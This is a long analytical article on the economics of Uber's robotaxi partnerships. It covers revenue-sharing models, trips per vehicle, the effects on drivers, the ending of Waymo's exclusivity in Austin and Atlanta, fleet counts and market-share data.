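Actual costs are probably higher than in this example. Uber reports that autonomous cars on its app often make 25 or more trips a day, yet their rides still earn it less than rides with drivers. A car that Uber owned, making 25 trips a day at $17 each, would earn it less per ride than a car with a driver only if it cost more than $393 a day, compared with $375 in the example. New services spread the cost of a depot and a remote team over few cars, which may explain some of the difference. But most driverless cars on Uber belong to Waymo,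 so Uber's profit on those rides depends on how the two companies divide the fare.

### Who pays when a car sits idle?

On the August 2025 call, Khosrowshahi described three ways of splitting the money with a partner. He expected Uber to use all three within five years, depending on what each partner needed, and declined to say which applied to Waymo.

Khosrowshahi described a "merchant model" in which Uber pays the partner a set amount, per trip or per day, and keeps whatever passengers pay. Uber loses money on an idle car if it pays by the day, but the partner takes that loss if Uber pays only for completed trips. Khosrowshahi said that the partner's revenue would be very predictable and that Uber would take the risk, so he probably had a daily payment or a guaranteed number of trips in mind.

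Under the agency model, Uber and its partner split each fare, much as Uber does with its drivers. Both companies earn less on a quiet day, but the partner also has to pay for the idle car, so it bears most of the loss.

In the licensing model, Uber or a financing partner owns the car and pays the developer for the software, by the month or by the mile. The owner bears the cost of an idle car. A monthly fee adds to that cost because the owner owes it however little the car is used, while per-mile charges fall when the car drives less.

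The table below applies each model to the $75,000 car from the example. It assumes a merchant partner receives $320 a day and an agency partner receives 75 percent of fares. In both cases, the partner pays for the car, its upkeep and its software, and Uber pays the other costs of $2.50 a trip. In the licensing row, Uber owns the car and pays for everything.

| Model | Uber's profit at 25 trips | Partner's result at 25 trips | Uber's profit at 15 trips | Partner's result at 15 trips |
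|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | $42.50 | $7.50 profit | −$102.50 | $52.50 profit |
| Agency | $43.75 | $6.25 profit | $26.25 | $76.25 loss |
| Licensing | $50 | $75 in software fees | −$50 | $45 in software fees |

The terms are invented, but the pattern would be similar with other reasonable numbers. When the cars are busy, Uber earns about the same in all three models. On a quiet day, it still makes money under the agency model but loses heavily under the merchant model. A merchant partner gains from a quiet day because it receives the same payment while its car uses less power and wears less. Uber would therefore need a contract that requires the partner to keep its cars available.

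Khosrowshahi considers the merchant model an advantage for Uber because, he argued, Uber has more demand than anyone else and can promise partners an income that competitors can't. Such a promise is a good way to attract a developer that has no passengers of its own, but it is safe for Uber only if demand is as reliable as he believes.

Mahendra-Rajah made a similar argument for owning cars. When an analyst contrasted the Lucid deal with the Waymo partnership, which needs less of Uber's capital, he replied that buying vehicles need not make the economics worse. He said the Nuro and Lucid deal would probably be better for Uber because it combined the car and the software. The example supports him at 25 trips a day, when Uber earns slightly more as the owner than under the agency model, but at 15 trips owning the car would leave Uber about $76 a day worse off.

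Even if the margins became equal, Uber would have to buy the robotaxi and bear the risk of its resale value falling. At $1.29 a trip and 25 trips a day, a $75,000 car would earn Uber about $11,800 a year after interest. Uber can earn the same amount from the same number of rides with drivers without buying a car.

### How busy are the cars?

Khosrowshahi's main argument for putting robotaxis on Uber is that they will get more trips there. According to *Uber Quartalszahlen*, Uber said in November 2026 that daily trips per robotaxi were in the high 20s in its mixed markets, where robotaxis and drivers work side by side. That was within the range Khosrowshahi had given in August. Uber contrasted it with the low double digits for Waymo and Tesla in markets they had opened that year. In the example, a robotaxi would make a healthy profit at Uber's figure and a loss at the figure for Waymo and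 Tesla.

The comparison favours Uber because a new service usually takes time to find passengers. Waymo's cars had been on Uber in Austin since March 2025, but Uber compared them with markets less than a year old. Waymo's older services in San Francisco and Phoenix would be a fairer comparison.

In August 2025 Khosrowshahi said that the average Waymo in Austin and Atlanta completed more trips a day than 99 percent of Uber's drivers there. That comparison favors robotaxis because many drivers work only a few hours, while a robotaxi can work almost around the clock. For example, a robotaxi that makes 25 trips in 20 hours completes more trips than a driver who makes 16 in eight hours, but it averages only 1.25 trips an hour, compared with the driver's two. The daily total still matters more to the owner of an expensive car.

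Neither figure measures how much money the cars make. A car that completes 30 short trips can earn less than one that completes 20 long trips. This is a particular concern in Austin while Waymo's cars stay off freeways. Uber also hasn't published how many miles the cars drive empty for each trip, or said whether its averages include cars that are charging or under repair. The August range described what cars "often" achieve, not an average across all partners.

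Slower driving may also reduce what a robotaxi earns. In August 2026 Khosrowshahi said autonomous vehicles were "to some extent" slower than human drivers. A slower car completes fewer trips in a day, and passengers in a hurry have less reason to choose it.

The cars may also be busy partly because there are so few of them. Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars during the evening rush and 300 in the middle of the night. A fleet of 300 robotaxis could be busy at all hours, but in a fleet of 1,000, 700 would sit idle at night. The first few hundred robotaxis in a city can therefore get many more trips each than the next few hundred.

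Uber has an advantage over a company that runs only robotaxis, because it can keep a small fleet busy all day and rely on drivers for the rush hours. A robotaxi-only company would need extra cars for those hours or would have to turn passengers away. Uber's advantage should last at least through 2027, because it plans an average of only 100 driverless cars per city. It will shrink if Uber later adds so many robotaxis that they also have to cover the busiest hours.

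### Is a robotaxi cheaper than a driver?

Stephanie Brinley of Mobility Global told Observer that companies still had to prove that running a robotaxi fleet costs less than paying drivers. In the worked example, a $17 ride with a driver leaves $13.21 for the driver and insurance after Uber's profit and other costs. A robotaxi making 25 trips a day would cost $12.50 for the same ride, or 71 cents less, but one making 15 trips a day would cost $17.83.

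A saving that small would not lower fares much. Brinley expects robotaxis to have little effect on what most households spend on transport over the next five to ten years, because there will be too few of them to affect the national market.

Ed Kim, president of the automotive research firm AutoPacific, told Observer that wider deployment was at least two or three years away and depended on cheaper hardware. He expected the next few years to be the hard part for Uber, which has to balance costs, prices and investors' enthusiasm. Kim's timetable fits Uber's target, since 2,000 cars across 20 cities would still be a small deployment.

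Uber largely agrees with Kim about hardware. In August 2025 Khosrowshahi said affordable vehicles would be harder to get than good software, because the robotaxis then available in large numbers were "pretty expensive". He named Baidu's car as an affordable exception, but the rule on Chinese driving software keeps it out of the United States. A year later he said Rivian's robotaxi, due on Uber in 2028, would be very affordable to build.

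He answers doubts about profit by pointing to Uber's earlier products. On the November 2025 call, he said that almost every new product starts at a loss while Uber builds up supply. Once there are enough vehicles, he said, waiting times fall, more people book, and they will pay more. He said Uber had done this 10 or 15 times, including with taxis, motorcycles and three-wheeled rickshaws. While a new product loses money, Uber funds it with the higher margins on premium and business rides. Mahendra-Rajah gave delivery as an example of how margins can improve. Delivery's margin, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, rose from just over 2 percent of bookings in late 2023 to almost 4 percent two years later.

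Those earlier cases are only a partial guide to robotaxis. Uber has a good record of filling vehicles with passengers, which is what a robotaxi most needs. But the drivers and couriers brought their own vehicles, and Uber could reduce its losses by cutting discounts or bonuses. Khosrowshahi said Uber could make those products profitable "tomorrow" if it wanted to. Uber can't cut the cost of a robotaxi it has already bought, or a software fee that another company sets, in the same way.

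The premium rides should easily cover the losses while the fleet is small. If all 2,000 cars lost $50 a day, Uber would lose $36.5 million a year. Its adjusted operating income was $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### A tenth of one percent of trips

At 25 trips a day each, 2,000 robotaxis would handle 50,000 of Uber's roughly 44 million daily trips and deliveries, or about 0.1 percent. Uber's profits in 2027 will therefore hardly depend on whether a robotaxi ride earns $2 or loses $3.

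If Uber reached its ambition of 120,000 vehicles, at 25 trips each they would make 3 million trips a day, nearly 7 percent of Uber's current total. At the example's profit of $50 per vehicle per day, the fleet would earn about $2.2 billion a year. At 15 trips per vehicle per day, it would lose the same amount. Much of that profit or loss would go to the vehicles' owners, and Uber hopes most of those owners will be outside investors.

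If robotaxi rides were just as profitable as rides with drivers, Uber would gain only from rides that drivers would not have given. These could come from new customers or from people who now give up because no driver is available. Uber believes that robotaxis increase demand in this way, and its evidence comes mainly from Austin and Atlanta.

### Drivers and demand in Austin and Atlanta

Uber's business grew quickly in both cities after Waymo's cars arrived. On the November 2025 call, Khosrowshahi said that Uber was growing more than twice as fast in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta as in the rest of the United States. In August, he had said that Waymo seemed to have a "positive halo effect" in Austin, where people were excited to try a self-driving car, but that it was too early to see this effect in Atlanta.

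Khosrowshahi said it was too soon to tell whether the robotaxis caused the growth. All three cities may have been growing faster than average anyway, and Uber and Waymo had reason to choose places with rising demand. Atlanta may also have benefited from a change in Georgia's insurance rules, one of several that Mahendra-Rajah credited with lowering Uber's costs. A better test would compare these cities, before and after the launches, with similar ones that had no robotaxis.

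Drivers also seem to have done well, at least by the measure Uber chose. Khosrowshahi said that drivers' hourly earnings in Austin, where Uber then had the most autonomous vehicles, had "outpaced" the rest of the country. He could have meant that drivers earned more or that their earnings grew faster, but either would suggest that the robotaxis had not yet pushed hourly pay down.

Hourly earnings can rise while drivers as a group lose income. If robotaxis take some trips and some drivers leave, those who remain may be just as busy as before, and Uber's hourly pay figures would not show the fall in total pay. To rule this out, Uber would have to publish the number of drivers in Austin, their hours and their total pay, preferably after deducting the cost of running their cars.

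The effect on drivers is likely to be local at first. At 25 trips each, the 500 or so Waymos on Uber make about 12,500 trips a day, roughly as many as 780 drivers making 16 each. Drivers in Austin and Atlanta could notice that. The planned 2,000 robotaxis would do the work of about 3,100 such drivers, while Uber had 9.4 million drivers and couriers worldwide in late 2025.

Drivers could notice a change in their schedules before one in their average pay. A robotaxi fleet that runs all day takes many of the steady trips between the rush hours, so rush-hour trips make up more of drivers' work. Some drivers would welcome shorter shifts at busy times, but those who depend on a full day's work would earn less. If too many of them left, Uber would have to pay more to get drivers for the evening rush, which would reduce the benefit of combining robotaxis with drivers.

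### Too few drivers abroad

Uber's immediate problem outside the United States is a shortage of drivers. Excluding currency effects, its ride bookings grew 17 percent in the third quarter of 2026, 1 to 2 percentage points less than Khosrowshahi had expected, according to *Uber Quartalszahlen*. Zacks reports that drivers worked more hours in October, particularly in Brazil and India, so the shortage may already be easing there.

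Szumski worries that a lasting shortage could force Uber to adopt robotaxis faster than it would like, at the expense of its unit economics. Uber might then have to accept a higher software fee, or put cars in cities where they would make too few trips.

This is unlikely in the near term, because Uber has named no launch city in Brazil, India or Canada, where it is short of drivers. In Brazil, much of the competition is for motorcyclists. Khosrowshahi said in August that food delivery companies were bidding for the same riders who carry Uber's passengers. A robotaxi can't replace a motorcycle at a similar price. In the worked example, the car alone costs $2.40 a trip at 25 trips a day, before software, charging or insurance, which is more than the fare for many short motorcycle rides in India.

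A shortage of drivers would help robotaxis most in rich cities, where fares are high and drivers are expensive. Canadian cities fit that description better than Brazilian or Indian ones. But robotaxis can't make up for missing drivers in Toronto until a partner has cars and permission to run them there.

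## Does Uber's plan work if Waymo and others sell rides in their own apps?

Uber's plan can work even if Waymo competes with it, as long as several other companies build good driving software but lack enough passengers of their own. In June 2026, Waymo took about 15 percent of ride-hailing spending within its service areas in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where it sells rides in its own app. That was slightly less than in January. Waymo is a serious competitor, but Uber and Lyft still take most of the spending there. The greater danger for Uber is that only Waymo and one or two other companies ever run large driverless fleets, because they could then keep their cars off Uber or charge it heavily for them.

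### The case for a shared app

Uber expects many companies to develop good self-driving systems, as happened with large AI models. No single developer could then dictate terms to Uber, and most would be looking for passengers.

A new robotaxi service can lose riders if it sells rides only in its own app. Suppose a developer starts with 100 cars in part of a city. Someone who opens its app at a busy time may find no car nearby, or may want to go somewhere the cars can't, and may never try again. On Uber, the same person gets a car with a driver, and the robotaxis take the trips they can handle. Because drivers cover the rush, the developer can keep its fleet small enough to stay busy in quiet hours.

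In August, Khosrowshahi told analysts that a self-driving business needs dispatch, fleet operations, charging, insurance and dealings with regulators as well as software, according to The Next Web's *Uber says it's building "the world's largest platform for autonomous vehicles"*. A developer that joins Uber can avoid building all of that in every city. Khosrowshahi treats this advantage as something Uber still has to show. In November he said the next phase was to deliver results that "demonstrate Uber's advantage as a platform", InsideEVs reported.

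*Booking.com of robotaxi*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, makes a useful comparison in its title. Hotels have their own websites, but they also list rooms on Booking.com and pay a commission, because an empty room earns nothing. An idle robotaxi earns nothing either. The comparison is weaker when there are few suppliers. A large city has hundreds of hotels but may end up with three robotaxi companies, any of which might be big enough to manage without Uber.

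### The case for a few winners

Analysts at the American investment firm Wedbush argued in 2025 that data and scale would leave only a few winners in self-driving, and that those winners would keep the customer relationship.

A large fleet encounters rare situations more often, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and its developer can use them to improve the software. Better software makes it easier to get permits and run cars without operators, which allows a larger fleet. The developer also spreads its research costs over more rides. A company that starts late has to pay for the same research with fewer cars.

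Keeping the customer is a separate step that depends on whether people care which robotaxi they get. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* argues that Waymo competes on the quality of the ride, which is private and predictable, while a human driver may cancel, take a wrong turn or make small talk. Passengers who value this have a good reason to open Waymo's app first. If passengers in general saw all robotaxis as much the same, they would probably use whichever app had the nearest car.

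A company with its own cars, software and app also keeps the whole fare. In its Booking.com comparison, Sacra estimates that such companies have roughly 60 percent of the fare left after paying the direct costs of the ride, before research and other overheads (their contribution margin). But they have to finance vehicles that cost $50,000 to $175,000 each.

Those overheads are large. Alphabet's Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division contains other businesses, so the figures don't give Waymo's own loss, but they don't show that selling rides directly is profitable yet. Waymo can afford to wait for profits because it raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

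More developers are succeeding in some places than in others. In August 2026 Waymo was the only company selling driverless rides in California, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. In Las Vegas, Waymo, Zoox and Motional all had driverless services by early December. Zoox was also gaining users. Apptopia, which estimates mobile app use, found that Zoox's share of monthly users across three robotaxi apps rose from 15 percent to a quarter between January and June. A monthly user may take only one ride, so Zoox's share of trips could be much smaller.

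### What ends in January 2028, and what doesn't

Waymo's exclusive arrangement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta ends in January 2028, when Waymo plans to open its own app in both cities. Its cars are to stay on Uber until at least May 2028.

The exclusivity dates from 2024, when Uber and Waymo announced that passengers in the two cities would be able to book Waymo's cars "only on the Uber app". Customers would request an ordinary ride, such as an UberX, and Uber would decide which of them got a Waymo.

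| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | A smaller partnership in Phoenix ends |
| 24 July 2026 | Uber confirms that Waymo has given notice of its own app in Austin and Atlanta |
| 4 November 2026 | Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, explains the decision to Bloomberg |
| January 2028 | Waymo's app is due to open in both cities, which ends the exclusivity |
| May 2028 | The current contract runs out |

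Several headlines treat the last two dates as one. The title of InsideEVs' November article describes the partnership as "ending". The title of Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) means that Waymo will stop using Uber's cars, although Waymo owns them. Vimal (2026) reports more exactly, in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership*, that the contract allows Waymo to enter the two cities on its own from January 2028. For about four months from then, passengers there should be able to book a Waymo in either app. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) confirms that Uber intends to keep listing the cars until the agreement ends.

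It is unclear what will happen after May 2028. The Financial Times reported in July that Waymo had discussed leaving the partnership, but Observer pointed out that the existence of Waymo's own app doesn't determine when its last car will leave Uber. In Nashville, Waymo sells rides both in its own app and through Lyft, under a partnership that isn't exclusive for either company. A new contract with Uber could work the same way. As of early December, neither Waymo nor Uber was reported to have renewed the deal or set a date for withdrawing the cars.

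Phoenix is a weak precedent. Uber told reporters that the cars left its service there when the contract expired, and that the programme had only just over a dozen vehicles, according to Quartz (2026). Uber said it would bring in another self-driving company there.

Uber also gains something from the end of exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta. Its spokesperson said the change would let it "launch with other AV providers in those cities", according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. So the contract has kept Uber's other partners out of two of the cities where it has the most experience with robotaxis. May Mobility, which works with Uber in Arlington, already has a commercial service in Atlanta and would be an obvious candidate.

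### A quarrel over who gets which car

Mawakana told Bloomberg that customers wanted a more consistent experience. Uber customers can set a preference for autonomous rides, but they get a human driver if no Waymo is nearby, which she called "a little bit of a crapshoot". She said Waymo had used partners in its early days because it lacked scale.

She is complaining about the practice Uber's argument depends on. Uber keeps robotaxis busy by sending each customer whichever suitable car is close, so it can't also promise everyone a robotaxi. A passenger who insists on one may have to wait even when a car with a driver is nearby.

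Uber says it offered to add a separate robotaxi option and that Waymo declined. If so, Waymo probably had other reasons for leaving besides inconsistency. A company that expects to run its own app across the country would want the passengers' accounts and payment details in Austin too. The Straits Times reported in December that Uber still plans to offer such an option for its other partners "as availability and reliability improve". With small fleets, riders who choose that option will have to wait longer.

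The companies have other complaints, most of which the Financial Times attributes to anonymous sources. Waymo complained about the cleanliness of its cars and how Uber routed them. Uber complained that the cars dropped out of service in bad weather and called the deal's financial terms unsustainable. Infobae also reports that dozens of empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in Atlanta in May, which Waymo blamed on Uber's routing technology. Uber brought up Waymos driving past stopped school buses in Austin.

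The dispute over terms matters most for Uber's strategy. If the leading developer got a deal that Uber can't sustain, it had the stronger bargaining position, as we would expect if the Wedbush view is right. But a company that is still negotiating has an incentive to call the current terms unsustainable, and neither side has published them.

Webull's *Waymo Eyes Uber Exit as Robotaxi Rivalry Heats Up* reports that Waymo and Uber are also lobbying for competing state policies, and that Uber favours "hybrid networks", presumably services that combine robotaxis with human drivers. If a state gave such networks an advantage, Uber would have less need to persuade developers that it is useful to them.

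Khosrowshahi replied on the August earnings call that Waymo's product was "impressive", but that Uber didn't want to depend on any one partner. He added that Uber's rides business was "really strong" in San Francisco and Phoenix, where Waymo has operated for years, and that trip growth there was accelerating. Uber hasn't published figures for either city.

Investors remain doubtful. Uber's shares fell more than 4 percent on the day of the July news. Even after three weeks of progress with Zoox, Nuro and Motional, they closed at $64.56 on 4 December, barely above their lowest price in a year, *Uber Aktie* (2026) reports.

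### Waymo's fleet and its targets

Waymo had about 4,500 vehicles in November 2026, more than the 4,000 given in most reports. The best counts come from safety recalls, because a company has to tell the regulator how many vehicles each recall covers.

| Date | Waymo vehicles | Average monthly increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 1,500 | – |
| November 2025 | About 2,500 | 170 |
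| May 2026 | 3,791 | 215 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 100 |
| End of 2026, reported goal | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| End of 2027, reported goal | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The two figures for 2025 are estimates from S&P Global (2025). The May 2026 figure comes from a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration letter acknowledging a recall over flooded roads (NHTSA, 2026). A June letter lists 3,871 vehicles but covers only cars with the older, fifth-generation driving system (NHTSA, 2026). The latest figure comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, in which Rivers (2026) writes that the recalls appear to cover the whole fleet. A recall may include cars that are out of service or in testing, so fewer than 4,488 may be carrying passengers.

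Waymo will almost certainly miss the goal of 8,000 cars if that means cars in service. It would have to add about 3,500 in December, roughly five times as many as it added in the previous seven months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) attributes both goals to unnamed people who spoke to Semafor, and they may have meant vehicles ordered or built.

Money is unlikely to stop Waymo from reaching 20,000 vehicles. At Sacra's range of prices, 16,000 more would cost between $0.8 billion and $2.8 billion, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo intends to use some of its $5 billion loan for the expansion. Getting the cars onto the road is harder, because Waymo would need to add almost 1,200 a month from its November total, 12 times its recent pace. Much of that growth would have to come from its new electric van, the Ojai. *Waymo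 opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (AutoTechInsight, 2026) reports that only about 300 Ojais were in commercial service around September. The freeway problems may also lead Waymo to expand more slowly.

Uber's target looks small even if Waymo falls far short of its own. If Waymo added 100 cars a month, it would end 2027 with about 5,800, nearly three times the 2,000 that Uber expects. Uber's total probably includes some of Waymo's cars.

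The number of cities is more certain. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that Alphabet counted 15 in the United States in October. InsideEVs gives the same number but also writes that Waymo uses its own app in "over two dozen other U.S. cities", which can't be right unless that figure includes cities where service has yet to open.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

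Other companies' fleets are harder to compare with Uber's because few companies count only driverless cars. Tesla sells rides in its own app and has launched its Cybercab in Austin, but its paid rides in the San Francisco Bay Area have had a person in the driver's seat, so those cars would not count toward Uber's total. Zoox's federal exemption limits how many vehicles it may add in a year, but doesn't show how many are in service.

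The largest Chinese operators had fleets of similar size a year before Uber expected to reach 700 robotaxis. Pony.ai reported 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and aimed for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide reported about 750 in October 2025. Both totals include some robotaxis with operators on board. Baidu reported rides instead of fleet size, with a peak of 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

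Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu have apps or partners at home but still use Uber abroad, so their growth can put more cars on Uber's app, while Tesla's growth only adds to the competition.

### Why a company with its own app would use Uber

Zoox offers rides through both its own app and Uber. It started with its own app in Las Vegas and then joined Uber, and it plans to do the same in Los Angeles, joining Uber there in 2027, according to RTTNews' *Zoox Robotaxis Now Available On Uber Platform In Las Vegas* (2026). Uber gives Zoox an extra source of passengers, whereas it has been Waymo's only source in Austin and Atlanta.

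The worked example of a robotaxi's costs suggests when a developer would earn more through its own app than through Uber. Suppose a developer owns its car and software and lists the car on Uber, which keeps a quarter of a $17 fare. The developer receives $12.75 and spends $1.50 on charging, tyres and repairs, which leaves $11.25. If the passenger books in the developer's own app, the developer keeps the full fare but also pays for card fees, customer service and marketing. If these cost $2.50, as they do for Uber in the example, the developer has $13 left after the same $1.50 in running costs.

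A trip on Uber therefore earns the developer an extra $11.25 if the car would otherwise have been empty, and loses it $1.75 if the passenger would have booked directly. If *p* is the share of Uber trips that fill otherwise empty cars, the developer gains from using Uber when 11.25*p* > 1.75(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 13 percent. A new service with idle cars should easily exceed that share. A company whose cars are always full gains nothing, because every Uber passenger replaces a direct one.

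On these invented terms, Waymo's change of mind makes sense. It had few customers of its own in Austin and Atlanta when it arrived, and hopes to have enough by 2028 to fill the cars itself. The calculation leaves out what a direct customer is worth later. Someone who downloads Waymo's app in Austin may use it on a trip to Phoenix, so Waymo could reasonably leave Uber before it can fill its cars on its own.

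Some evidence suggests that Uber can bring riders to a robotaxi service quickly. CleanTechnica (2025) reported YipitData estimates in which Waymo got off to a much faster start in newer cities, including Austin, where it was available only on Uber. But by then Waymo was also better known and had better software, so it is unclear how much Uber contributed.

Zoox most plausibly wants passengers. It has Amazon's money and designs its own vehicle, so it needs Uber's capital less. The deal also came with a joint arrangement that makes Uber and Zoox the official ride-hailing and robotaxi partners of MGM Resorts, which owns many of the large hotels on the Strip.

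Pony.ai has more to gain from local partners. Few passengers in Europe know it, and in Zagreb it also works with Verne. Pony.ai could build an app for the city, but it would have to advertise it to people who may already have Uber on their phones. Uber can also help it reach visitors, who rarely download a new app for a short stay.

Nuro and Wayve have a simpler choice because they sell driving software and have no ride-hailing business to protect. Uber offers them passengers, fleet services, capital and a large order. Ride-hailing data from Uber's AV Labs could also help smaller companies catch up with Waymo, which would support Uber's case for many suppliers. But that data comes from cars with human drivers, so it doesn't show how a developer's own system behaves when it makes a mistake, and Waymo has far more experience of that.

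### Market shares where Waymo has its own app

Cities where passengers can choose between the apps provide the best test of the two views.

| Measure | Result that would favour Uber | Result that would favour Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's share of spending | It levels off while Uber keeps growing | It keeps rising as the fleet grows |
| Uber use among people who try Waymo | It falls no faster than among other people | It falls faster |
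| Waymo's cars | Many miles without a passenger | Few miles without a passenger |
| Other driverless services | Several, in the same city | One or two across the country |

The shares come from YipitData, a market research firm. Its estimates for 2026 appear in Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber*, which draws on a Business Insider story.

| Area | Waymo's share in January | Waymo's share in June |
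|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 16% | 15% |
| Los Angeles | 17% | 15% |
| Phoenix | 19% | 16% |

YipitData collects emailed receipts from about 1.5 million active customer accounts and counts rides that begin and end inside Waymo's service area. It measures share of spending, so Waymo's share of trips could be higher or lower, depending on its prices. YipitData also warns that Waymo's share can fall when it expands into districts where it is less popular at first. Waymo was expanding its Bay Area service area during those months, and it had stopped freeway rides in May.

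A longer comparison has the same problem. The investment firm BOND published YipitData estimates in which Waymo went from zero to 27 percent of San Francisco bookings between August 2023 and April 2025. The lower figure of 15 percent for June 2026 doesn't show that Waymo lost customers in the streets where it started, because its zone had grown well beyond the dense city centre.

Krishnamurthy shared the 2026 estimates online during a discussion of Uber's competitive position, though he said Uber relies on its own tracking for decisions. The estimates support his side, since Waymo's share had stopped rising in all three places while its fleet grew. Even so, 15 percent of the market is a lot for other companies to have lost. They can sell as many rides as before only if the whole market has grown by about 18 percent.

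Waymo's share is much smaller across California as a whole. It completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Donnelly, citing the state regulator, puts Uber and Lyft together at 25 to 27 million trips a month. If that older total still holds, Waymo has between 5 and 6 percent of the three companies' combined trips. JPMorgan analysts expect it to have 7 percent of the American market by 2030, Sherwood News reports.

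### Do people who try Waymo give up Uber?

YipitData also followed individual riders and found little sign that Waymo was why they used Uber less. *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix who first used Waymo's app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among those who had tried Waymo and by 13.2 percent among the others. Total ride-hailing trips rose by 11 percent in the Waymo group.

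On this evidence, Waymo mostly added rides, but Uber got none of the increase. The Waymo group averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first period, about 82 percent of all their rides. A fall of 13.8 percent leaves about 16 trips, or about 63 percent of their later total.

The sample is also small and unusual. The riders who tried Waymo had been taking 72 percent more Uber trips than the others, and they chose to try it, perhaps because they were about to travel more anyway. The fall of about 13 percent in both groups does not contradict Khosrowshahi's claim of accelerating growth, because the study left out new customers and followed people who already used Uber, some of whom inevitably stop using it.

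Earlier card data looked worse for Uber. In Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025), Uber customers' spending on Uber had been rising before their first Waymo ride, but fell from an average of $189 in the quarter before that ride to $174 four quarters after it. But this comparison can't show what they would have spent without Waymo, and the YipitData study found that riders who never tried Waymo also cut back.

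Earnest Analytics found a stronger sign of loyalty to Waymo. More than 33 percent of Waymo's customers were still returning 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23 percent for Uber and 14 percent for Lyft. But Waymo's earliest customers were enthusiasts, and later ones may be less loyal.

### Empty cars and human drivers

Waymo's own service may have too many miles without passengers, a problem that Uber says a shared app would solve. According to Hubbard, 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 were without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the second. The cars drove 18 percent more miles but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The California Air Resources Board put the share of empty miles for ordinary ride-hailing cars at 38.5 percent in 2018.

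Hubbard's possible causes are that Waymo added cars faster than it gained customers, sent cars out to prepare for new districts, or distributed them poorly while freeway service was returning. The last two would be temporary. If Waymo has more cars than its customers need, it has a reason to keep some on Uber after May 2028.

Trips per car suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Waymo's half a million rides a week across 4,488 vehicles works out to about 16 a day per vehicle, well below the high 20s that Uber reports in its mixed markets. But cars in service must average more than 16, because Waymo gives its rides as "over" 500,000 and some of the vehicles will be under repair or in testing.

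Uber's argument also depends on having enough human drivers to cover rush hours, and robotaxis may be making that work less attractive. Știrile ProTV reported data from Gridwise, a company that analyses drivers' earnings, showing that hourly pay fell during 2025 in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco while the national median rose by 1 percent. This appears to contradict Khosrowshahi's claim that hourly earnings in Austin had outpaced the country, though the two may have used different periods or definitions. Researchers told Business Insider that the data can't show that robotaxis caused the fall.

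Gad Allon, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies gig work, called a 15 percent share for Waymo a serious shock to drivers. He expects drivers to wait longer between trips at first, and then some to work fewer hours or quit. Khosrowshahi has said that Uber already recruits fewer drivers in some cities with autonomous vehicles.

Las Vegas offers an earlier test than Austin or Atlanta. Waymo recently began selling rides there in its own app, Motional's cars are available on Uber, and Zoox's cars are available both on Uber and in Zoox's own app. If Zoox gets many of its trips from Uber and keeps its cars on Uber as its own app grows, other developers will have a good reason to do the same.
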